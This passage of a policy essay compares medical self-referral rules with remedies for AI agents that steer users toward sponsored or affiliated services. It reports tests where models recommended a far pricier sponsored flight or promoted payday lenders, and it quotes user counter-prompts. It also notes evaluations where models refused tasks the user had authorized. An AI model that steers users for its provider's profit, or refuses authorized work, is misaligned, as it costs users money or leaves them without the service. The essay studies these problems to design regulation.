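Separation often means a second trip for the patient. Rosen (2011), in *Ruling means changes for MRI, CT services*, notes that many Marylanders were used to having scans at their orthopaedic surgeon's office. A feverish patient who has to walk to a pharmacy also bears a burden that insurance claims don't record.

Separating prescribing from selling would also remove any other benefits that on-site pharmacies give patients. Chen, Gertler and Yang looked for such benefits in Taiwan and found none. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure were no more likely to keep taking their medicine when their clinic had its own pharmacy, and avoidable complications were no less common. But the researchers didn't measure the time patients saved.

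The loss is greater where nobody else provides the service. Taiwan waited until an area had enough independent pharmacies before enforcing its rule there. *Consumption of pharmaceutical drugs in exception region of separation for drug prescribing* (Yuk, Han and colleagues, 2015) describes how South Korea exempted some regions to protect access. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Congress debated self-referral, defenders of American doctors' investments argued that doctors in underserved areas were often meeting a need that nobody else would meet.

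Maryland's cost commission found that the state had fewer radiotherapy centres per person than most of its neighbours and might need more in rural areas. It didn't blame the self-referral law. But if the law does discourage new centres, some cancer patients will have to travel a long way for radiotherapy, which can take place every weekday for several weeks.

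## Do disclosure, lower fees and outside approval work without separation?

Separation can make care slower and harder for patients to get, so governments and insurers often leave the financial tie in place and try to limit the harm. They can tell patients about the tie, pay less for the service or require someone else to approve it. The evidence for reducing use is strongest for outside approval and weakest for disclosure. None of these measures reliably removes only the care that patients don't need.

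### Advisers who disclosed exaggerated more

Disclosure is the usual first response to a conflict of interest, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, find it in virtually every policy on the subject. A client who knows about the conflict is supposed to discount the advice, but has to guess by how much.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of disclosure using jars of coins. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the full results for 147 students and six jars worth between $10 and $30. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Clients read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value, earning more for an accurate guess.

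Some advisers also earned more when the client's guess was accurate. The others earned more when the client guessed too high, and in half of these groups the client could read about this incentive in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
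| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, advisers exaggerated about twice as much. Their advice rose by $4, but clients strayed from it by only about $2.50 more. Clients therefore earned less, although the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

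Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to give their advice less weight, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Students tended to undervalue the coin jars, which was a flaw in the experiment because inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but clients lost money because their individual guesses were more scattered.

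Cain's second experiment, with 261 people, used four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers had the recent prices of similar homes, and each client kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Disclosure therefore increased exaggeration, as it had in the experiment with jars.

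Disclosure can also pressure the client to follow the advice. A client who learns that the adviser earns a commission may trust the advice less but follow it anyway, because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure worked better in later experiments. In 2009 the accounting researchers Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that it reduced bias if clients could also punish their advisers. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging advisers from accepting conflicts than by warning clients about them.

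In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that the favourable results apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A doctor who owns a scanner and sincerely believes in scanning does not appear to be lying.

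Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that showing clients biased and unbiased advice side by side helped them correct for bias. The "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment offered no such comparison, which may be one reason the labels changed so few choices.

### Lists of suppliers and registers of payments

Since 2011, Medicare patients must be given a list of other suppliers before an advanced scan in a doctor's office, normally with at least five within 25 miles. GAO's figures on self-referred scans stop in 2010, so they can't show whether the lists changed anything.

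Even a patient who reads the list learns only where else to have the scan. If the scan is unnecessary, having it elsewhere wastes as much money, though the doctor no longer profits.

Since 2014 the US government has also published Open Payments, a searchable register of what drug and device companies pay doctors. Few patients seem to use it. In a national survey that Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues reported in 2017, 12 per cent of adults knew that such information was public, and 5 per cent knew whether their own doctor had received a payment.

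A register can still influence doctors because they may not want their names in it. The marketing researcher Tong Guo and colleagues studied a 2009 Massachusetts disclosure law by comparing doctors on either side of the state's borders. Prescriptions for brand-name statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics fell on the Massachusetts side. But the state restricted gifts and meals from drug companies at about the same time, so publicity may not explain the whole decline.

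Disclosure to the insurer might be more useful than disclosure to the patient, because an insurer can compare thousands of bills. In 2013 GAO recommended that Medicare require doctors to mark self-referred tissue examinations on the bill. The health department refused, saying that a marker wouldn't address overuse. As of March 2024, GAO had heard of no further action.

### Lower fees for scans

The inducement model doesn't predict whether a lower fee leads to more treatment or less, and the imaging cuts of 2007 don't settle the question. Medicare had often paid more for a scan in a doctor's office than for the same scan in a hospital outpatient department. The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 capped the office fee at the hospital rate starting in 2007. GAO calculated that the fee for a common type of brain MRI fell from $1,025.51 to $611.29, and that the cap affected almost every MRI scan and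 about nine in ten CT scans.

The last four rows of the table come from GAO's later report on self-referral.

| | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare spending on doctors' imaging | $13.8 billion | $12.1 billion | −12.7% |
| Imaging tests per patient | 1.99 | 2.05 | +3.2% |
| Self-referred MRI scans | 0.56 million | 0.62 million | +11% |
| Spending on self-referred MRI | $419 million | $297 million | −29% |
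| Other MRI scans | 2.44 million | 2.43 million | Almost none |
| Spending on other MRI | $2.008 billion | $1.279 billion | −36% |

The cap saved money. GAO attributes an 11.1 per cent fall in spending to the cap alone, and smaller falls to other fee changes and to patients leaving traditional Medicare for private plans. An increase in tests per patient offset part of the saving.

The rise in self-referred scans may not mean that doctors were making up for lost income. Tests subject to the cap grew by 7.4 per cent per patient, compared with 2.0 per cent for other tests, but most of the advanced scans were subject to the cap, and advanced scans had been growing faster than other tests for years. Medicare officials asked GAO to compare the two groups' growth before 2007, but GAO declined because it was studying whether patients could still get scans. Self-referred MRI had also grown faster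 in 2006 than it did in 2007, so the fee cut may have slowed the growth without stopping it.

By 2010, self-referred MRI scans had reached 0.70 million, and spending on them was back up to $370 million. The machines were still profitable at the lower fee, so owners still had a reason to use them.

### Lower fees for tissue samples

In 2013 Medicare cut its fee for the most common examination of biopsy tissue (billing code 88305) by 33 per cent. The part of the fee that pays for preparing the specimen fell by 52 per cent (McDowell, 2012, *88305 TC cut, molecular code decision, PQRS details*), while the part that pays a pathologist to read it rose slightly.

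The health department told GAO that the fee cut had "significantly reduced the financial incentives" for self-referral, according to American Medical News (2013). GAO replied that the cut did nothing about the incentive to provide more services, G2 Intelligence reported. Suppose a practice spends $50 to examine each specimen and the fee falls from $100 to $70. Sending 12 specimens instead of 8 used to add $200 in profit and now adds $80, so the practice still earns more by sending 12.

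Use of the code changed little after the cut. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, counted 19.9 million services in 2013 and 20.2 million in 2019 (*Part B Physician/Supplier National Data*). These totals begin in the year of the cut, so they don't show how doctors first responded, and they combine self-referred specimens with all the others. A 2014 pathology blog post, *Bye Bye 88305 Sung to American Pie*, suggested that few if any in-office laboratories had closed, but it gave no count.

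Equal profit margins would remove doctors' financial reason to choose one service over another, but an across-the-board fee cut would equalize them only by chance. If the cut pushes a fee below what a service costs to provide, doctors lose money on patients who need it.

### One payment, however much care

Medicare has dealt with the specimen problem more directly for prostate biopsies. Since 2015 it has paid one amount for examining all the tissue from a biopsy, so the practice earns nothing for extra specimens. It still earns more by performing more biopsies.

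Capitation applies the same principle to all of a patient's care. A practice or health plan receives a fixed yearly sum for each person and keeps what it doesn't spend, so every scan costs it money, whether or not the patient needs it.

The best evidence comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s. In Seattle, researchers randomly assigned some families to a health plan that received a fixed sum per member, and others to free care from doctors who charged for each service. People in the fixed-sum plan had about 40 per cent fewer hospital admissions. Most were no less healthy as a result. But among people who were both poor and in bad health at the start, those in the fixed-sum plan spent more days in bed and had more serious symptoms.

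The plan's doctors and organization also differed from those of ordinary practices, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed sum. A 2011 laboratory experiment by the economist Heike Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues did isolate the effect of payment. Medical students chose how much care to give imaginary patients, and their choices determined how much money went towards treating real ones. They gave too much care when they earned a fee for each service and too little when they earned a fixed sum per patient. Patients who needed little care did better under the fixed sum, and those who needed a lot did better under fees.

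Johnson and Rehavi found a similar trade-off in childbirth. Caesareans were less common in the HMO's hospitals, but serious tears and heavy bleeding were more common. A fixed payment reverses the adviser's bias, which helps only if too much care was a bigger problem than too little.

### Asking permission first

Prior authorisation means an insurer must approve a service before it will pay. GAO recommended in 2008 that Medicare consider this for advanced imaging, and the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission later proposed it for doctors who order unusually many scans. Medicare had adopted neither proposal by June 2012. In 2014 Congress passed a law that would have made doctors consult approved software before ordering a scan, with prior authorisation for those who most often ignored the software. Medicare abandoned the programme in 2024 without ever refusing a payment under it.

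The evidence on drugs is much better. In 2023 the economist Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied low-income Medicare patients whom the government had randomly assigned to drug plans with different rules. Requiring authorisation for a drug reduced its use by 26.8 per cent. About half of the patients who went without it took a related drug instead, and the rest took none. Authorisation rules saved $96 per patient a year and cost about $10 in paperwork.

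This design shows that the rules caused the fall, and few studies of self-referral can establish cause. The results don't indicate how many of the patients who took nothing would have been better off with the drug.

Insurers wrongly refuse some requests for approval. The US health department's inspector general examined requests that large private Medicare insurers had refused during one week in June 2019, and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules. According to the health research group KFF, private Medicare insurers refused 6.4 per cent of requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against about one refusal in nine and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so most of the other refusals may have been sound.

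In the American Medical Association's surveys, more than nine in ten doctors say that prior authorisation also delays care, though doctors dislike the process and have an interest in reporting delays.

An insurer isn't neutral when it decides whether to approve treatment, because it keeps the money if it refuses. It also relies largely on what the doctor writes, and a doctor who wants a scan approved can describe the symptoms to support the request. Prior authorisation therefore sets one interested party against another, and a good decision for the patient depends on their errors cancelling out.

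### A second opinion

A second doctor who won't provide the treatment has less reason to favour or oppose it. In 1974 the doctor Eugene McCarthy and Geraldine Widmer reported on a programme in New York that sent patients to another surgeon before elective operations. The second surgeon disagreed with about 18 per cent of the recommendations when the consultation was compulsory, and with about 30 per cent when patients had asked for it. Patients who ask for a second opinion probably have doubts already. Disagreement doesn't prove that the first surgeon was wrong.

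Twenty-eight per cent of the Zurich dentists recommended a filling to a patient who was known not to need one. If he had sought a second opinion and agreed to a filling only when two randomly chosen dentists both recommended it, his risk of an unnecessary filling would have fallen to about 8 per cent (0.28 × 0.28).

The same rule makes undertreatment more likely. Suppose a patient does need a filling, and each dentist has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. Requiring two dentists to agree raises the chance that the patient goes without it to 19 per cent. These calculations also assume that the dentists' mistakes are unrelated, but dentists who trained together may share a bad habit.

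Unless a programme requires it, patients rarely get a second opinion when their doctor may have a conflict of interest. Getting one takes time and money, and they don't want to insult their doctor.

### Asking an AI model for a table first

Users can ask an AI assistant for a comparison without offending anyone. *Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026) tested whether asking for one protects them from sponsored recommendations. It repeated Wu and colleagues' flight test on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In that test, the website's instructions favour an airline that costs about twice as much. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message and ran each version 100 times on each model.

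| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

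The last request reduced the rate to 1 per cent or less in eleven of the twelve models and to 8 per cent in the other, a small IBM model. By contrast, an instruction from the website to serve only the customer reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 per cent.

The title overstates the table's effect. The request that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and in the open models that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Nobody tested a table on its own. The safest conclusion is that models mostly obey a user who gives them a clear rule for choosing, even when the company's instructions favor a different choice.

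The result looks solid for the models tested. The researchers used three models to classify the answers. How often the sponsor won without a request depended on the classifier (47, 65 or 71 per cent for the open models), but the rate after the table request was below 2 per cent with all three. However, the test did not include any Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 series models.

The flight task also makes it easy to protect the user, because both flights and their prices were already in the conversation and the model only had to compare them. An agent that searches for its own options could leave out the cheaper one, and a neat table would then make an incomplete search look thorough. And because the traveller needed a flight, the test doesn't show whether a table would stop an agent from buying something the user didn't need.

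The researchers also repeated the payday-loan test, but they didn't try any of the protective requests on it. The open models promoted a lender to a user in financial trouble in 958 of 1,000 trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200. Someone who can't pay the rent may take the first offer, and a table of payday lenders would only help them find the least bad lender.

### Which measures have the best evidence?

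The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence is that they reduce use or steering, not by how much they help clients, which few of the studies measured.

| Measure | Strength of evidence | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Strong for drugs, from random assignment to plans | The adviser's motive, and the insurer's motive to refuse |
| Fixed payment per patient | Strong that use falls, from one large randomized trial and laboratory work | The risk of too little care, especially for poor and sick patients |
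| A clear rule from an AI user | Strong in one simulated task, untested elsewhere | Options the agent never shows, needless purchases, users who don't know to ask |
| Second opinions | Moderate, from old programmes without random assignment | Shared habits, and clients who never ask |
| Lower fees | Strong for spending, weak for volume | The reward for each extra service, unless the margin disappears |
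| Disclosure to the client | Mixed, with some experiments finding harm | The tie itself, and the client's ignorance of what they need |

Lower fees rank below second opinions only because the remedies are ranked by their effect on use. An insurer that mainly wants to spend less would rank lower fees near the top, since the cap on imaging fees saved Medicare more than a billion dollars in its first year even though patients had more scans.

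## Which of the medical rules would work for AI agents?

The Stark law works mainly by stopping Medicare from paying for services that result from prohibited referrals. Most users of AI agents have no insurer paying for their tools, so this sanction has no direct equivalent. But some remedies that are slow or expensive in medicine, such as second opinions, cost very little when software provides them.

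### How agents differ from doctors

People who pay their own bills have a reason to object to a $40 translation, and an agent can ask them before it spends the money. But they have no equivalent of Medicare, which sets fees, keeps a record of every claim and can demand money back. At work, an employee makes the request and the employer pays, which is closer to the position of the insured patients in Lu's Beijing experiment. The financial tie increased unnecessary prescriptions only for those patients. A large employer could refuse to pay for referrals to affiliated services, as Medicare does.

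A second opinion from a doctor takes another appointment, but a different company's model could check an agent's decision for perhaps two cents. In the invented audit of 1,000 documents, the agent made 270 paid referrals, 111 of them unnecessary. Checking all 270 would cost $5.40, and if the second model caught half of the unnecessary ones, users would save about $2,200. If it wrongly blocked a tenth of the 159 referrals that users needed, about 16 people would get an inadequate translation, so a warning would be safer than a veto. The second model may share the first one's preferences if both were trained on similar text, and it can't easily tell which options the first agent left out.

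The Stark law bans financial ties outright partly because nobody can find out what a doctor would have ordered without one. An auditor with the right records can rerun an agent's task without the tie, so a regulator could target only ties that change the agent's choices. Wu and Bao (2025) warn in *Advertising in AI systems* that AI answers vary so much that a violation may be hard to reproduce. That would undermine a rule about single answers, but it matters less for a rule about averages over thousands of runs.

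Thousands of doctors decide separately whether to order a scan, but a company can change millions of its AI agent's choices overnight with one line of instructions. Regulators therefore have fewer organizations to watch. The Stark law's exception for shares in large listed companies would not suit AI agents, however, because one AI company's referrals could noticeably raise the profits of a business it partly owns.

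Agents can also be biased when nobody has paid. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an agent that pays more than necessary for a record player because the seller opposes animal cruelty, a value the agent learned in training. A rule about financial ties would not cover this case. Wu and Bao describe a mixed case, where a company trains its next model on users' reactions to sponsored answers. The model may go on favouring the sponsor after the contract ends.

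Genasci Smith, Wu and King argue in *Designing Loyalty* (2026) that private lawsuits alone won't work, because users can't see the steering and each loses little. The False Claims Act pays insiders to expose hidden ties, but only where someone has billed the government, so a similar reward for private purchases would need a new law.

### What existing law covers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, explain how it applies that power to recommendations. Endorsers should disclose a connection with the seller that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of what they say, unless the audience would expect that connection. An assistant that recommends a hotel for a hidden commission seems to fall within the Guides.

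The Guides fit self-referral poorly. They define an endorsement as a message that appears to reflect the views of someone other than the advertiser, so an assistant that praises its own maker's product may not be endorsing anything. An agent that silently calls a paid tool may not send the user a message. Genasci Smith and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether regulators will enforce the Guides against agents that act without the consumer's direct involvement.

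The FTC's power over unfair practices is broader. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so hidden steering could meet that test. But the AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues list were about false marketing, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated claims for its AI lawyer, not conflicts of interest.

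The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) comes closer to a ban on self-referral. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers (very large companies designated by the European Commission) from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. Ranking includes the results of virtual assistants, even if the user sees only one result, so an agent's single recommendation could count. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the ban covers only the services named in each designation, and the Commission's first list, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants.

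Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which coding agents choose between, may soon come under the DMA. In June, the European Commission took the preliminary position that both should be designated as gatekeepers, even though neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) reported that the decision was in draft by October and due the following month.

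Designation would not necessarily stop Amazon's coding agent from choosing Amazon's cloud. The DMA defines ranking as something that happens on search engines, marketplaces, virtual assistants and similar services, so the Commission would probably have to designate the agent as well. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced a separate inquiry into whether the DMA can deal effectively with cloud practices.

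Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies to online platforms, meaning services that spread their users' content to the public, such as marketplaces and social networks. A shopping assistant inside a marketplace could be covered, but a private conversation with a stand-alone agent may not be. Liu adds that neither this article nor the Endorsement Guides includes a method for measuring whether a company's assistant is steering people.

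Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, has the strictest standard. An agent must act loyally for the client's benefit and may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work unless the client consents. Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the AI agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, even though the client got the item within budget.

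The duty doesn't automatically extend to AI companies. The law treats software as a tool, and Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to treat the provider as the user's agent either, because the user doesn't control the provider. The provider often has more control over the AI agent than the user does. Riedl and Desai note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranks the platform's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's.

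### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Senator Mark Warner introduced the most detailed American proposal, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026. The bill has no other listed sponsor and went to the commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), would let people send an agent of their choice to shop or manage accounts on large platforms. In return, the agent's provider would register with the FTC and accept duties to the user. Under the draft, an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must keep records that the user can see. It may not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user agrees and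 the second agent has the same duties. This last rule would help with commissions hidden further down a chain of tools.

Users couldn't sign these duties away. The bill as introduced included similar duties, such as one against self-dealing, and the same ban on waivers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under the June draft, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

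The draft's wording leaves two gaps. First, it forbids benefits to the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software, but the money from a referral goes to the company. A court might close that gap by relying on the user's reasonable expectations. The second gap is harder to close. The ban on self-benefit applies only if the user is worse off, so the FTC would have to show that the referral was bad for the user, which the Stark law does not require.

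The draft also depends on prerequisites that are not yet in place, including protection for privacy and security when agents deal with platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would put a duty of loyalty on both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent, starting with fields such as health and finance. Both would have to disclose referral fees and similar ties, avoid steering that materially undermines the user's interests, and use the user's data only for the task unless the user consents to more. They would also need the user's approval for certain high-stakes actions, but not for every step, because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

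Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, also want agents to have the duties of human advisers. They expect companies to object that models are too complex for anyone to guarantee their loyalty, and they answer that this would be a reason not to release the agent. Their answer goes too far if the law requires perfection, since human advisers make mistakes too, but it is more persuasive if the law requires only a low average rate of steering, which a company can measure.

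Several groups are trying to make loyalty testable. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* suggests independent audits and simulations. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests agents against legal duties in 47 scenarios, and cautions that the pass rates describe only those scenarios. One failure it found was the model refusing tasks the user had authorized. A badly designed loyalty rule could encourage that kind of undertreatment.

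### A self-referral rule for agents

A duty of loyalty is a general standard, which a court applies after the event. It can cover bias that nobody paid for, but each case needs evidence of disloyalty. A rule in the form of the Stark law would be narrower and easier to prove. It might look like this, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies whose agents have more than a million users a month, counting all companies under the same ownership, and operators of tools that pass an agent's task to someone else |
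| Referral | Recommending, calling or buying a particular service, or writing it into code |
| Financial tie | A stake of 5 per cent or more, held in either direction, or any payment, discount or credit from the supplier |
| Listed services | Travel, retail goods, loans, insurance, investments, cloud services, professional services, and paid search or data tools |
| Ban | No referral to a listed service with a tie, whether or not the user needed it, unless an exception applies |
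| Exceptions | (a) The user asked for that service by name. (b) It adds nothing to the user's bill, now or later. (c) The company earns the same whatever the agent advises. (d) The company has passed an independent paired test, and the agent shows the price and an unaffiliated alternative before it commits the user. |
| Advertising | Labelled advertisements at market prices are not a tie if they are separate from the answer and the agent can't tell who bought them |
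| Penalty | The company repays what it earned from the referral plus any extra price the user paid. Knowing violations cost three times as much and bring a fine, and insiders who report them receive a share. |

An ownership stake counts whether the AI company owns part of the supplier or the supplier owns part of the AI company. Amazon and Google, for example, sell cloud services and have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A rule that covered only an AI company's own investments would miss those stakes.

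The penalty departs from the Stark law, under which the supplier loses the whole payment. A traveller who has taken a $1,350 flight shouldn't necessarily get all of it back from a company that earned $13.50 in commission. But repayment has to be large enough to deter. If regulators catch a share s of forbidden referrals, each of which earns the company k and costs it F when caught, steering is unprofitable only if

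s × F > k.

If a $600 flight would have served the traveller as well, F is $13.50 + $750 = $763.50, and catching 2 per cent of cases is enough to make steering unprofitable. If the agent instead sends someone to an affiliated service that makes the company $4 and costs the user no more than a rival would, F is only $4, so a company that is caught just gives back what it made. Even with triple repayment, regulators would have to catch more than a third of these cases.

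One setting affects every user, so an auditor who finds it in a sample of the logs can apply the repayment to all the referrals it influenced. Regulators could not do this with surgeons, because they could not assume that one surgeon's contract explained the others' referrals.

### The rule applied to a flight

If an agent can book either a $1,350 flight that earns its provider a 1 per cent commission or a $600 flight that earns no commission, the rule forbids the agent to recommend the $1,350 flight unless an exception applies. Nobody has to prove that the $13.50 influenced the agent, which matters because few models in Wu and colleagues' flight test responded consistently to the size of the commission.

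The company could comply by refusing commissions and charging $10 for each search, whether or not the user books. A fee for each booking wouldn't qualify under exception (c), since the company would earn nothing if it advised the user to stay home.

Under strict liability, the agent can't recommend the best flight without an exception if the airline offering it pays the commission. Exception (d) allows the recommendation if the company has passed the test and the agent shows another flight beside it. Overall, the rule suits this case well, because the tie is easy to identify and users lose little if the commission disappears.

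### The rule applied to a coding agent

If a developer asks Google's coding agent to build a website and store its files, the ban applies because Google owns one of the cloud services the agent could choose. It applies even if Google never told the model to prefer that service. This is an advantage over a rule about intent, because Catal and colleagues' results couldn't establish intent.

If the developer already uses Google's cloud and says so, exception (a) applies. Otherwise the company would need exception (d), and the agent would have to show a comparable rival's price before writing the first file, because early choices tended to carry over into later ones. This would add one question at the start of a project, which is a small burden compared with years of bills.

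The paired test is the weak point, because it can't remove a preference learned in training. The auditor can compare the model with unaffiliated ones instead, but only roughly. The 39-point bias that Catal and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Flash would exceed any sensible limit, but Qwen 3.6 Plus's 3 points might reflect ordinary differences between models. The auditor would therefore need to set a higher limit for trained preferences than for a commission that a company can switch off.

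### The rule applied to a search tool

The rule works worst when a model calls its maker's own search tool. Suppose each search costs the user one cent, and the agent makes 30 searches for a question that needed three. The user overpays by 27 cents, and across ten million such questions a month, users would overpay by $2.7 million.

A ban would be clumsy. The agent would have to show an alternative before each one-cent purchase, or send users' questions to a rival search company, which could reduce speed and privacy. Under a flat subscription, exception (b) would apply, and the company would have a reason to search too little.

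A better rule would exempt integrated tools up to a small limit, say 50 cents a task, and let the user lower the limit or choose a different tool. The in-office exception in the Stark law began with ordinary conveniences such as blood tests and ended up protecting MRI scanners. A limit in cents can't expand that way, but a company could split one expensive task into several cheap ones, so the limit should apply to everything the agent does in response to one request.

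### Four other measures

The draft rule combines several ideas that a government could also adopt separately. The table compares them on the same three cases.

| Measure | Flight commission | Maker's cloud | Maker's search tool | Likely way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft self-referral rule | Strong | Useful, but hard to test | Needs a small-cost exemption | Inflated payments for advertising |
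| Ban on commissions alone | Strong | No effect | No effect | Buying the supplier |
| Equal margins | Strong if exact | Hard to calculate | Possible | Moving the profit to another part of the company |
| Independent tool selection | Strong | Strong for the choice of cloud | Doesn't limit the number of searches | Writing requests that only the affiliate can meet |
| Mandatory paired tests | Strong | Partial | Useful | Training the preference into the model |

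A ban on commissions is the simplest measure. It would help small shops that can't afford to pay for referrals, but it would favour Google and Amazon, which own suppliers, over an AI company that owns none. It could also make agents keep work they should pass on, because in the translation example the company earned less from a referral without a commission than from doing the job itself. A seller might replace the commission with a large "research partnership", much as Tuomey hospital's payments to surgeons took the form of salaries.

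A standard commission percentage doesn't produce equal margins, because 3 per cent is $40.50 on a $1,350 purchase and $18 on a $600 one. For a cloud provider, the relevant margin depends on everything the customer may spend over the years, which nobody can calculate reliably. A company could also report equal margins on each referral while an affiliate collected an annual bonus. Even equal margins didn't make selfish AI sellers honest in Erlei's experiment.

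Under independent tool selection, the agent would describe what it needs, and a separate organization would choose the supplier. This resembles separating prescribing from dispensing and has the same limit, because the agent still decides whether the user needs a paid service. The cousin's letter could go to an honestly chosen translator even if no translator was needed. The agent could also steer the choice by asking for a translator "with direct access to the user's existing files", which only the affiliate has.

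The selector would need safeguards against its own conflicts of interest. Warner's June draft would bar the FTC from recognizing a certifier that earns most of its revenue from any single agent provider or large platform. A similar rule would still let a selector earn 45 per cent of its revenue from one company, or all of it from the industry as a whole.

Mandatory paired tests would have been the hardest measure for medicine to use. In the invented translation audit, 1,000 documents gave a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. To enforce a limit of 1 point, an auditor might want a margin of 0.5 points, which would take about 18,000 documents because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Running each document twice at five cents a run would cost $1,800. Grading the results to find which referrals were unnecessary would cost far more.

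Tests can also detect harm that a ban on ties permits, such as when an agent makes too many searches because its instructions reward thoroughness. But a company could still pass by training the preference into its model. Testing would therefore be safer if combined with a ban on the ties that are easiest to identify, such as commissions.

### Integrated tools may work better

An agent's maker can design its search tool, storage and payment system to work together, which may reduce errors and cost. In that case, a rule that pushed users towards a clumsy combination of outside services would harm them. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy items from other companies' websites without the user leaving Amazon's app. This is convenient, but Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

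Doctors made a similar argument for owning scanners, and the evidence only partly supported them. The question is easier to settle for software, because an auditor can run the same task with the in-house tool and with a rival and compare the results blind. Until someone makes that comparison, a complete ban on in-house tools would be hard to justify. Exception (d) puts the burden of testing on the company, which has the data and earns the profit.

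### Advertising pays for free access

Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the duties in Warner's bill could strain businesses that depend on advertising and profiling, and push them towards subscriptions. Some users, probably the poorer ones, would then lose access.

The draft rule therefore allows labelled advertisements that don't influence the agent. It forbids only the more lucrative arrangement in which the agent itself does the selling. The ban could still reduce revenue, though no public figures show by how much. But biased advice can cost users of a free service more than a subscription would. Overpaying by $750 for one sponsored flight costs as much as nearly eight years of ChatGPT's $8-a-month plan.

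Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) proposes that governments build public AI models free of commercial pressure. This would keep AI accessible without advertising, but taxpayers would have to continue funding the public models as the best models improved.

### Competition may punish steering

A company that gives bad advice should lose customers to one that doesn't. Schneier on Security argues that trust could distinguish one AI service from another, especially for companies that sell subscriptions, and Anthropic already promotes its refusal to accept ads. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) also supports competition, saying that users should be able to change agents freely and that new companies should compete on equal terms with the largest.

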